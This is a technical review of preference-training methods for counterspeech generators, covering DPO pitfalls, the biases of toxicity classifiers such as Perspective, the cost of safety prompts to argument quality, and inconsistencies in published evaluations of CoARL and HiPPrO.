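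Their fix, HyPO, replaces the reference model's $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ in the loss with $\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})$, so a reference model that prefers the wrong reply counts as neutral. In the example, the margin becomes $0.1 \times (-8) = -0.8$ and the weight rises to 0.69. When the reference model prefers the chosen reply, HyPO is identical to DPO. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO in tests of general instruction-following.

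A better reference model doesn't solve the problem. About 45% of the pairs in a standard dataset had a negative $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ even when the reference model had already gone through preference training.

HiPPrO's pairs are especially prone to premature satisfaction because the model wrote the rejected reply and a person wrote the chosen one, and a model usually assigns higher probability to its own text. ORPO avoids this problem because it has no reference model, but Kumar and colleagues got nearly the same toxicity from DPO and ORPO, so premature satisfaction may not have mattered much in their experiments. Comparing the model's log-probabilities for the two replies before training would show how many pairs are affected.

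### Pairs that are too easy

Wadhwa and colleagues' pairs have the opposite weakness. Every rejected reply supports the hate, so the model can reduce the loss just by learning to oppose it. If the model lowers a rejected reply's log-probability by 30 and leaves the chosen reply's unchanged, the loss is 0.049 and the pair's weight falls to about 0.05, a tenth of its starting value. By then the model may have learned nothing about intent, tone or accuracy.

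*More is Less* (2025) found a related problem in safety training. DPO appeared to learn surface style instead of safety when a simple classifier could easily separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Pairs that combined responses from GPT-4 with the model's own were this easy to separate. Pairs that were very hard to separate also made poor training data, because the two responses might barely differ in safety or the labels might be contradictory.

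Large differences can also help. According to *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026), pairs with a large gap in quality scores trained faster and gave better results on a general benchmark, while pairs with small gaps made plain DPO worse. The two findings are compatible if the large gap is in the property the developer wants to train. For example, a pair can differ greatly in toxicity but have the same topic, length and author.

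One test that takes little compute is to train a small classifier to tell chosen replies from rejected ones without seeing the request. If it is nearly always right, the language model can also learn to favor the chosen replies while ignoring the request. For intent pairs in which each reply appears once as chosen and once as rejected, such a classifier can't do better than 50%.

Another shortcut arises when the chosen and rejected replies have different authors. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of chosen responses for training a small model to refuse unsafe requests. Refusals written by people were improbable under the model, and training towards them made it refuse too often and forget earlier skills. Refusals the model wrote itself, with the help of a special instruction, avoided both problems. This is a reason to generate both counterspeech replies with the model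 being trained and have people or classifiers choose between them.

When preference pairs are too easy, the training loss drops almost to zero, but intent conformity and accuracy on new posts don't change. It helps to add near misses, which are replies that oppose the post but have the wrong intent, insult the poster or contain a factual error.

### Longer replies

After DPO, the replies of Wadhwa and colleagues' base model grew in every language:

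| Language | Average length before DPO | After DPO | Change in length | Change in judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.4 | 43.0 | +41% | +23% |
| Basque | 24.8 | 29.6 | +19% | +3% |
| Italian | 32.0 | 40.7 | +27% | +21% |
| Spanish | 35.1 | 43.8 | +25% | −2% |

The Spanish replies became a quarter longer but didn't score better, so length alone doesn't explain the gains in English and Italian. Length still makes those gains harder to interpret, because the judge prefers long replies.

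DPO can make replies longer partly because it adds up log-probabilities over the whole reply. If training raises the log-probability of each token in a chosen reply by 0.05, a 30-token reply gains 1.5 and a 43-token reply gains 2.15. The longer reply contributes more to the margin for the same improvement per token. If the chosen replies in the data also tend to be longer, the model can learn to favor length itself.

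Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO kept lengthening a model's responses after their quality had stopped improving. They found that smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference model during training, relied more on length. A length penalty didn't stop quality from declining later in training.

One of Wadhwa and colleagues' samples shows what the extra words can be. In reply to a post claiming that LGBT people have no place in a civilised society, the fine-tuned model copied one background sentence and added a remark about tolerance, while the DPO model copied two and then asked whether "we are not a civilised society". In another sample, DPO made the reply shorter and better. The fine-tuned model answered racist abuse about who counts as British with irrelevant background sentences about skin-tone swatches and lipstick. The DPO model kept only the relevant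 sentence, about jobs, though it copied that word for word.

The simplest remedy is to match the lengths of the two replies in each pair. Another is to change how the loss counts tokens. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces a version of DPO that is less influenced by length. This version produced outputs that were 10% to 40% shorter, with better results. Filtering for displacement can accidentally worsen the length bias, because the unadjusted CHES score tends to be lowest for pairs whose chosen reply is longer. Razin and colleagues adjusted the score for length to avoid this.

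### An assertive reply that is false

Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate DPO's advantage over fine-tuning with replies to a post that calls all Muslims "intolerant criminals" and demands their expulsion to make Britain safer. The fine-tuned model replied that a violent minority doesn't make all Muslims guilty. The DPO model replied that "the majority of ISIS are not Muslims". Wadhwa and colleagues prefer the second reply because it refutes the post explicitly and agrees with the background text.

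The model's claim about who belongs to the group is false, because ISIS is an Islamist organisation whose members profess Islam. One of the background sentences, "These terrorists, ISIS, are not true Muslims", is a religious judgement about what the faith permits. The model turned it into a factual claim that a hostile reader could refute in one line.

The false reply also answers the wrong point. The post blames all Muslims for what some have done, so the useful answer is that the actions of some members don't make a whole religion guilty. The fine-tuned model produced a generic version of that answer. The human reference reply was better than either because it added that most of the Muslim world condemned ISIS.

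A single sample can't prove that DPO caused the error, but the training data did nothing to discourage it. The rejected replies supported the hate, so the pairs contained no example of a reply that opposed the post but was factually wrong. Toxicity and stance classifiers would probably miss the error too, since the false reply is polite and strongly contradicts the post.

A developer could add this kind of mistake to the data. For the same post, the chosen reply might be "Most Muslims condemn ISIS, so it can't speak for them", and the rejected one "Most ISIS members aren't Muslims, so it can't speak for them". Both oppose the post with the same confidence, but only the chosen one has a true premise. Testers should list the factual claims in a sample of replies and check each one. Comparing them with the background text isn't enough, because the paper judged this example consistent with its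 background.

### Training past the best point

Reinforcement learning can overoptimise a reward model, and DPO has a similar problem even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human ones. Quality first rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost immediately, and many runs with weak limits on drift peaked after only a quarter of the data.

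A curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})}$$

$R$ is quality, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, after which more training makes the model worse. Developers don't know $a$ and $b$ in advance, so they have to find the peak by testing saved versions of the model.

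The training statistics don't show when preference training has failed. For models of the same size, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found no useful relationship between output quality and either the training loss or how often the model ranked a pair of responses correctly.

One reason preference training can fail is that a finite set of pairs leaves most possible replies unconstrained. Suppose one annotator prefers reply A to reply B, another prefers B to A, and the reference model considers them equally likely. The loss is lowest when A and B remain equally likely. This is true of a model that gives each a probability of 0.5, but also of one that gives both the same near-zero probability and puts nearly everything on a third reply, C, that nobody has rated. Experts who disagree about counterspeech can produce such pairs.

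Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, measured how bad the decline can get. They trained Llama 3 8B on summaries for four epochs, and GPT-4 compared its output with that of the original model:

| | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, win rate | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| SquaredPO, win rate | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

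Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, so checking for this drop early is worthwhile.

SquaredPO, their alternative to DPO, divides $\beta$ by the ratio of a reply's new probability to its original one. If a rejected reply's log-probability falls by 3, the effective $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 2.0 and the reply adds 6 to the margin. Under DPO, the log-probability would have to fall by 60 to add as much, so SquaredPO puts less pressure on the model to keep making rejected replies less likely. SquaredPO avoided the decline, but at about 51% it hardly improved on the untrained model. It used settings chosen for DPO, and better ones might help.

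Over 80 epochs of DPO, Wadhwa and colleagues would have shown a model about 120,000 pairs, counting repeats, or 32,000 if they used only the English data. Overoptimisation is therefore a plausible reason why their instruction-tuned model got worse, but so are the high learning rate and the easy pairs.

ORPO can also make a model much worse at general conversation. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models with six methods and scored their general conversation from 1 to 10. ORPO lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen3 4B's from 7.35 to 5.41, while SmolLM3 3B's barely changed. DPO kept all three models close to their original scores. Different settings might have prevented ORPO's drops. A developer who tests only intent and toxicity could miss this kind of damage.

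### Whether DPO removes toxicity or bypasses it

A model with a low toxicity score may still be able to write abuse. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO had changed inside GPT-2 medium. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states to find a direction that represents toxicity, then looked for vectors inside the network that point the same way. Activating one of these vectors makes insults and swearing more likely.

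Lee and colleagues prepared 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, but the loss on held-out pairs levelled off after training on about 6,000. The model's average toxicity on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors were practically unchanged. Small changes spread across many earlier weights had shifted the model's internal state so that it activated those vectors less often. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic capacity, and showed that a small change to the weights could restore the old behaviour.

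Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this account on four models. In each original model, they set only the toxic neurons to the activity they had after DPO. If those neurons were the main cause, toxicity should have fallen nearly as much as it did under DPO. The change achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B.

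The rest of the effect came from shifts across the whole network. Neurons that promote toxicity became less active, and neurons that counter it became more active. Many other neurons shifted in ways that raised toxicity, which partly cancelled the reduction. Copying only the helpful shifts into the original models reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in Llama and Gemma.

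Lee and colleagues were therefore wrong about how much the toxic neurons explain, at least outside GPT-2. But Yang and colleagues also found that DPO hardly changes the weights, which supports the broader view that the model keeps its capacity to produce toxic text. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) still cites Lee and colleagues for that view. Sinha and colleagues associate DPO with rotated internal features and ORPO with weakened ones, but the effects differed between model families.

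None of these studies used counterspeech, but a counterspeech model takes hateful text as input every time it runs, and such input is the most likely to activate any toxic capacity that remains. A developer should repeat the toxicity tests after any later fine-tuning, even for an unrelated purpose, and include the most abusive posts in the test set.

### A monitoring checklist

Before training, it helps to set aside about 100 posts and request every intent for each. It also helps to save the model several times during the first epoch and run the same requests on each saved version.

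| What to measure | Warning sign | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected replies, plotted separately | The chosen replies keep falling while the margin grows | Remove pairs with high length-adjusted CHES scores, or add a fine-tuning term |
| Share of sampled replies that support or avoid the post | Any rise | Return to an earlier version and inspect pairs in which both replies are good |
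| Share of pairs in which the reference model prefers the rejected reply | A large share, with little progress on those pairs | HyPO, or pairs that the model wrote itself |
| Accuracy of a small classifier that sees only the replies | Close to 100% | Add near misses and match the authors |
| Intent conformity, separately for each intent | No change, or a drift towards questions | Add pairs that differ only in intent |
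| Average length | Growth without better ratings at equal length | Match lengths within pairs |
| Factual claims, checked by a person | Confident claims that are false | Add false but opposing replies as rejected examples |
| Human preference against the version before DPO | A win rate that peaks and then falls | Keep the version at the peak |
| A short test of general conversation | A sudden drop | Lower the learning rate or raise $\beta$ |

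## Reducing toxicity without weakening the argument

A model can lower its toxicity score by leaving out insults, but also by no longer mentioning the hateful claim. Toxicity classifiers often can't distinguish the two, because their scores depend more on the words in a reply than on how the reply uses them.

### What a toxicity score means

Perspective, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, launched in 2017 and became the standard toxicity classifier in research. Like similar classifiers, it was trained on comments that people had labelled. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They point out that the instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it met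 either condition, so a blunt comment could count even if nobody would leave over it.

Detoxify, which supplied CoARL's toxicity reward, was trained on three datasets from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it treats profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Detoxify and Perspective normally score a reply without the post it answers, and Perspective scores only the first 501 characters.

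A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of readers would object to the text, or that it is worse than a text with 0.6. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on data in which half the texts were toxic. Even if a score $s$ were a correct probability for such data, it would be too high wherever toxic text is rarer. If a share $\pi$ of the new texts is toxic, the corrected probability $p$ follows from

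$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If 5% of replies are toxic, a reply scoring 0.7 has an 11% probability of being toxic, and one scoring 0.9 has a 32% probability. Real scores don't follow this calculation so neatly. CoARL's mean toxicity of 0.067 therefore doesn't mean that 6.7% of its replies are abusive.

### False alarms on good replies

Counterspeech often repeats the claim it rebuts. One expert reply begins, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". The reply mentions the slur without using it against anyone. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used hateful statements and expert-written replies from two datasets to test whether classifiers can make this distinction.

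| Classifier | Counterspeech flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Perspective, identity attack score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, insult score | 4.4% | 61.1% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 90 texts of each kind, with margins of error of up to about 10 points. Even so, Perspective flagged about one in five expert replies as toxic.

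When abusive replies are rare, that rate can make most of the flagged drafts false alarms. Suppose a generator writes 100 drafts, 10 of them abusive, and the classifier catches abusive drafts as often as it catches hateful statements. It would flag 18 of the 90 non-abusive drafts and about 6 of the 10 abusive ones. About three quarters of the flagged drafts would be non-abusive, and about 4 abusive drafts would get through.

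The error rate also varies with the group the reply defends. In a separate breakdown, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies to hate against Jewish people and 9.1% for people of colour, but only 0.8% for migrants. Replies with quotation marks were also wrongly flagged more often (2 out of 7, compared with 6 out of 83 without them). Seven replies is a small sample, but GPT-4 showed a similar gap on replies to misinformation (25% with quotation marks, 10% without).

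Naming a group can be enough to raise a toxicity score. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues also cite studies in which it disproportionately flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs. Nobody outside Jigsaw can establish why, because the company didn't document who the annotators were. Scores also vary across languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

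*HateCheck* (2020), a set of short test cases for hate speech classifiers, includes counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and negated hate among its harmless examples. According to *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Perspective classified 90% of the hateful cases correctly but only 48% of the harmless ones. The designers chose the harmless cases to be difficult, so the 48% doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary comments, but counterspeech is more like these difficult cases than like ordinary comments.

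### Abuse that scores low

Classifiers also miss hostility expressed in calm language. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including Perspective, in 2024. Perspective missed 20.9% of the toxic texts in Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. It missed 75.4% in ToxiGen, which is largely machine-written stereotypes without slurs, such as a statement that links people's worth to the melanin in their skin. It also missed 55% in a collection of real posts with implied bias.

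It flagged only 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless texts, although these are about the same minority groups. So by 2024, naming a group may have been less likely to trigger a flag than repeating a hateful claim about it.

The problem is partly the threshold. Given one hateful and one harmless text from ToxiGen, Perspective scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more stereotypes but also flag more replies that quote them.

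A condescending reply such as "I'm sure you did your best at school" would probably get a low score from a toxicity classifier, for the same reason a polite stereotype would. Training a model to lower that score could teach it to prefer the condescending reply to a better one, "Jews are not born greedy".

### The end of Perspective

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. From January, nobody will be able to score a new generator's replies on the Perspective scale that many older papers used.

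That scale was never stable. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts for testing language models, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark.

They have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so developers can still compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights and fixed versions. Detoxify's weights are public, but its training data gives it many of the same biases as Perspective. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name.

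### What hostile counterspeech does to a discussion

Despite these flaws, there are good reasons to keep counterspeech civil. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people whose first comment in one of 104 hate subreddits (forums on Reddit) contained hate speech. They formed 16,513 groups of three similar newcomers, in which one had received counterspeech, one some other reply, and one no reply.

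They matched the newcomers on 13 features, including the meaning of their comment, the activity in the thread and their earlier use of Reddit. To identify counterspeech, they ran each comment through a fine-tuned Llama model five times and accepted a label if it came up at least four times. In a manual check, 81% of the replies labelled as counterspeech were counterspeech. The outcome was whether the newcomer stayed, meaning that they later posted in a different thread of the same subreddit.

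| Reply | Average effect on staying | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Counterspeech | −2.0% | 0.001 |
| Hate speech | +3.1% | 0.001 |
| Only non-toxic counterspeech | −2.0% | below 0.001 |
| Only toxic counterspeech | +12.7% | 0.13 |

The main analysis found no significant link between the toxicity of counterspeech and whether newcomers stayed. The estimate for toxic counterspeech alone is large but so uncertain that it could easily be due to chance. Alternative analyses gave mixed results, including one in which more toxic counterspeech was associated with less activity over the following four weeks. We therefore can't tell from this study whether hostility drives newcomers away or keeps them. The study does give reasonable evidence that civil counterspeech slightly reduces participation, although people who stop posting may still hold the same views or have moved to another site.

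Hickey and colleagues found that, within the original discussion, more toxic replies drew toxic responses more often, whether the reply was counterspeech, hate speech or neither. They counted a response as toxic if its Perspective score was above 0.7, and they plot the rates without giving a single effect size. Even mild counterspeech drew toxic responses more often than other mild replies did, so politeness doesn't prevent a hostile reaction.

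This evidence is weaker than the matched comparison. The rates cover all responses to the reply, so some of the hostility may have come from bystanders. An already heated thread could also have produced both the toxic reply and the toxic response.

Human counterspeech in these forums was often hostile, with replies such as "ok incel". On average, it was 88% more toxic than replies that were neither hate speech nor counterspeech. Removing quoted passages and replacing common slurs barely changed the averages, so mentions of hateful language don't explain much of the difference.

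### What a safety prompt costs

Measures against toxicity can also weaken the argument. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) had Mistral 7B Instruct reply to 227 posts from a white supremacist forum, with and without a safety prompt. The prompt told the model to avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content" and to promote "fairness and positivity". They chose the first version of this 2023 model because it seemed to have had no safety training. Without the prompt, it gave unsafe answers to 64 of 113 dangerous or offensive requests.

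The safety prompt made the arguments weaker without making the replies more suitable. Seventeen volunteers rated 235 replies from 1 to 5. Cogency, meaning the number and logic of the arguments, averaged 3.04 with the safety prompt and 3.38 without it, a statistically significant difference. Suitableness, which covers politeness and whether the reply attacks the message instead of the person, averaged 4.59 in both cases.

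One post called Black people "things" with no place in the civilised world. With the safety prompt, the model's reply described the statement as harmful and ended with a call for "a more just and equitable society". Without the prompt, its reply was that no scientific evidence supports the claim, which at least addresses what the post said.

Bonaldi and colleagues also varied which part of the post the model had to rebut. The table shows the cogency ratings:

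| Part of the post to rebut | With safety prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The whole post | 2.78 | 3.53 |
| Its weakest point | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| Its hateful parts | 3.06 | 3.29 |
| The stereotype it implies | 3.27 | 3.48 |

Naming the stereotype recovered about two thirds of the loss that the safety prompt caused on whole posts. This is useful for anyone using a commercial model whose safety measures they can't remove. However, each row's ratings are based on few replies, and only the difference in the first row is significant.

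The experiment tested one prompt, which asked for positivity as well as safety. Safety training changes a model's weights and could have a different effect. The raters weren't counterspeech experts. Bonaldi and colleagues don't recommend removing guardrails altogether.

Bonaldi's 2025 thesis analyses the same experiment, so it doesn't add independent evidence. Its practical advice goes slightly further, recommending removing the guardrails where possible, or where the post has no clear argument to attack, and otherwise directing the reply at a specific part of the post. The thesis also reports that replies to a post's premises contained more facts than replies to its conclusion (rated 2.53 and 1.71).

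Lowering toxicity doesn't always weaken arguments. It didn't in CoARL, perhaps because the other rewards favoured strong arguments. The safety prompt in Bonaldi and colleagues' experiment was not paired with anything that did this.

### Whether firm denunciation is toxic

People disagree about how harsh counterspeech may be before it counts as toxic. Those who favour a strict standard can point to Hickey and colleagues' finding that toxic replies precede toxic responses. Harsh replies may also put off undecided readers. And a system that posts or drafts thousands of replies needs a rule that doesn't depend on whether its users feel their anger is justified.

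One argument against reducing toxicity is that a polite tone can make a hateful claim look like one reasonable opinion among several. People in the targeted group may want to see someone reject it plainly. Jigsaw's definition also rests on the assumption that toxicity drives people away, but it can engage some readers. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

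Hickey and colleagues' toxicity score doesn't separate insults from firm condemnation, so their results are inconclusive. "Calling refugees parasites is a racist lie" and "You are a racist liar" share their strongest words, but the first condemns a claim and the second attacks a person. IntentCONANv2 roughly follows this distinction by allowing denunciation but not name-calling.

A reply should count as toxic if it demeans the person or another group, even in mild language, but not just because it firmly condemns what someone said. Perspective's insult score comes closer to this standard than its toxicity score does, because the insult score flagged only 4.4% of the expert replies. It also missed most hateful statements, but developers could use a separate stance classifier to find replies that support the hate. Detoxify has an insult score too, which developers would have to test on counterspeech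 before relying on it.

Firm wording may help some classifiers. Gligorić and colleagues report that GPT models made fewer mistakes when replies to misinformation used words like "fake" and "lies", apparently because the disagreement was obvious. However, the paper's formulas and text define the two groups of replies in opposite ways, so this result needs checking before anyone builds on it.

### Filtering the training data

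Removing abusive examples from the training data is the most direct remedy, and the choice of data matters. Cima and colleagues compared versions of Llama 2 with and without fine-tuning on Reddit conversations. In reply to 128 toxic messages, the highest Perspective score from the three configurations without fine-tuning was 0.43, while every fine-tuned configuration produced some replies above 0.5. An analysis of 6,912 replies only partly supported the explanation that the models were copying toxic language from Reddit and the user's history.

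Filtering the training data with a toxicity classifier would bring the classifier's errors into the data. If a filter wrongly removed a fifth of IntentCONANv2's 9,532 training replies, as Perspective might, the model would lose about 1,900 good examples. Many of these would be replies that repeat a stereotype to rebut it, so the remaining replies would be vaguer. The filter would also tend to remove replies that contain African-American English or reclaimed slurs. It is safer to use the classifier to find suspicious replies and have a person decide which to delete.

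### Thresholds instead of averages

A low average toxicity score can hide a few abusive replies, so developers should also report the share of replies above a threshold. Cima and colleagues used 0.5, while Hickey and colleagues used 0.7, following Jigsaw's guidance. Neither number has a fixed meaning, and a threshold that works for news comments may work badly for counterspeech.

A better method is to collect a few hundred replies that experts have approved and set the threshold so that the classifier flags no more than, say, 5% of them. The developer should then check how many known abusive replies the classifier still catches. If it misses most of them, no threshold will make that classifier good enough. The developer should also check the false alarm rate for each targeted group, since the rate could average 5% overall but be much higher for replies that defend Jewish people.

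### Several classifiers

Combining classifiers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three classifiers each flag 20% of good replies and miss 37% of abusive ones. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would flag about 10% of the good replies and miss 31% of the abusive ones. If all three made the same errors, voting would change nothing. Perspective and Detoxify learned similar definitions of toxicity from Jigsaw, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

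A language model with suitable instructions is more useful as a second check. Gligorić and colleagues explained the difference between using and mentioning hateful language to GPT-4, gave it examples and had it reason step by step. Its false alarms on counterspeech fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. Examples alone reduced false alarms to 5.0%, and instructions alone to 5.4%.

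Models newer than GPT-4 may need less help, but *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that GPT-4o also labelled harmless comments as toxic. The second reader should see the hateful post as well as the reply, so that it can recognise a quotation that has no quotation marks. Developers can keep costs down by sending it only the replies that a cheap classifier flags, plus a random sample of the rest to catch condescension and stereotypes.

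### Review by members of targeted groups

Some judgements need people who know how a phrase sounds to the group it concerns. They can recognise a reclaimed word or a dialect, and may notice when a well-meant reply patronises them. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues want affected communities to help define toxicity for any successor to Perspective. Bonaldi likewise recommends more diverse annotators, including people who identify with the likely readers of counterspeech. Neither work measures how much such review would improve a generator.

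Members of a group will also disagree with each other, so a developer should keep their individual ratings instead of reducing them to one majority label. A reply that half the reviewers find patronising should be reviewed again, even if its average rating is acceptable. Reading hateful posts is more distressing for the people they target, so those reviewers' time is best spent writing the rules, setting the thresholds and judging the cases on which the classifiers disagree. The developer should pay them and limit their exposure.

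## Testing the finished generator

Hengle and colleagues measured an intent conformity of 0.944 and a mean toxicity of 0.067 for CoARL. Kumar, Bandhakavi and Chakraborty (2025), in *Counterspeech the ultimate shield!*, used CoARL as a baseline for HiPPrO and measured a conformity of 0.380 and a toxicity of 0.258. A conformity of 0.944 means that CoARL follows nearly every request, but at 0.380 it follows intents slightly worse than the untuned model it was built from.

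### One model, two sets of scores

Both teams tested these five systems:

| System | Intent, Hengle | Intent, Kumar | Toxicity, Hengle | Toxicity, Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate-Prune-Select | 0.295 | 0.247 | 0.126 | 0.146 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL, untuned | 0.528 | 0.391 | 0.321 | 0.341 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 0.828 | 0.533 | 0.038 | 0.001 |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned | 0.921 | 0.714 | 0.106 | 0.309 |
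| CoARL | 0.944 | 0.380 | 0.067 | 0.258 |

Every system scored lower for intent in the second test, but CoARL fell by far the most, from first place to fourth.

Different test posts are unlikely to explain the gap. For each intent, Hengle and colleagues have 740 replies in their test set and 2,748 outside it, while Kumar and colleagues have between 741 and 747 in theirs and between 2,748 and 2,753 outside it. Kumar and colleagues seem to have kept roughly the same test set and moved over 700 replies from training to development. Random sampling doesn't explain the gap either, because neither team used it to generate replies.

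The intent classifiers differ, but probably not by enough. Kumar and colleagues' classifier was right on 86% of human test replies. Suppose it were equally accurate on machine replies and spread its errors evenly over the three wrong intents. A system with a true conformity of $t$ would then score

$$m = 0.86\,t + \frac{0.14}{3}(1-t)$$

If CoARL's true conformity were 0.944, this classifier would measure about 0.81. It would measure 0.38 only if it were far less accurate on CoARL's replies than on human ones.

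The toxicity scores also suggest that the two teams tested different CoARL replies. Both teams say they measured toxicity with Detoxify, although both also link to Perspective in a footnote. Their scores for Generate-Prune-Select and untuned FLAN-T5 are close, so a different classifier probably doesn't explain why CoARL's score nearly quadrupled.

CoARL's results in the second test closely resemble those of an unfinished version that Hengle and colleagues tested after its explanation training but before it had an adapter for writing counterspeech. That version had a toxicity of 0.263 without examples, close to the 0.258 that Kumar and colleagues measured, and its word overlap with the human replies was also low. Kumar and colleagues may have run CoARL without its adapter, or with an instruction the adapter hadn't been trained on. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why DialoGPT's toxicity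 also tripled.

Kumar and colleagues don't describe how they ran CoARL, so the published numbers aren't enough to resolve the question. Someone would have to generate replies from the original weights with the original instruction and score them with both classifiers. Until then, neither 0.944 nor 0.380 is a reliable baseline for a new system.

### Gains that depend on the comparison

HiPPrO's own conformity score is 0.929, but the formula above can't give a score higher than 0.86, so the classifier's accuracy on human replies doesn't apply to HiPPrO's replies. Measuring its accuracy on those would require people to label a sample of them.

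The abstract reports an improvement of about 38% in intent conformity. The results table gives the gain over the best baseline as 0.384, which is the difference between HiPPrO's score and GPT-4's score of 0.545 without examples. But DialoGPT scored 0.714 in the same table, and HiPPrO's gain over DialoGPT is 0.215.

Another table from Kumar and colleagues lists HiPPrO as significantly better on toxicity than GPT-3.5 with examples. In their main results, however, HiPPrO has the worse toxicity score, at 0.087 compared with 0.012 for GPT-3.5.

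Hengle and colleagues' paper has similar problems. Its GPT-4 rows repeat the GPT-3.5 ones, and its description of the baselines mentions GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4, so it has no usable GPT-4 result. The abstract also reports a gain of about 4 points in argument quality. That gain can only be over the older systems, because GPT-3.5 with examples scored 0.914 and CoARL scored 0.824.

Anyone can find errors like these in a few minutes by recalculating each claimed gain from the results table. It's worth doing before copying a baseline into a new paper.

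### Testing with the training classifier

Hengle and colleagues used Detoxify both to reward CoARL during training and to measure its toxicity afterwards. To see why this is a problem, split a classifier's score for a reply into real quality $q$ and error $e$:

$$s(y) = q(y) + e(y)$$

Training for a high $s$ favours good replies, but also replies that the classifier overrates. A test with the same classifier then counts both as improvement. If $q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, and training simply selects replies with higher scores, the real share of the gain is

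$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If the replies' true quality and the classifier's error vary equally, only half of the measured gain is real. CoARL's toxicity score fell by 0.034 during reinforcement learning, so the real improvement under this assumption would be 0.017. Nobody knows the actual share for CoARL. A second classifier with different errors would give a fairer estimate, because training hasn't favoured the replies that the second classifier overrates.

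HiPPrO's test is circular in a less direct way. Kumar and colleagues didn't train HiPPrO against their intent classifier, but both models learned from the same labelled replies, so they may share the dataset's mistakes. For example, the dataset, IntentCONANv2, labels "Respect and understanding should prevail instead" as denouncing. If a generator learned to write this when asked for a denouncing reply, a classifier that had learned the same label would mark it correct.

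A classifier trained on another dataset would help, but that dataset might define the intents differently, so human labels are safer. With 100 labelled replies per intent, a conformity rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points for each intent and 3 points overall.

### An order for the tests

It makes sense to run the cheap tests first:

| Stage | Test | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
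| Intent | Request every intent for every post, and have people label a sample without seeing the request | A current model with a prompt that defines the intent |
| Toxicity | Score all replies with a classifier not used in training, and read the worst | Human replies that experts have approved |
| Relevance | Show a reader one reply and four posts about the same group, and ask which post it answers | 25%, the result of guessing |
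| Truth | Check every factual claim in a sample | The error rate of human replies |
| Human judgement | Have experts choose between replies without knowing who or what wrote them | The same current model |
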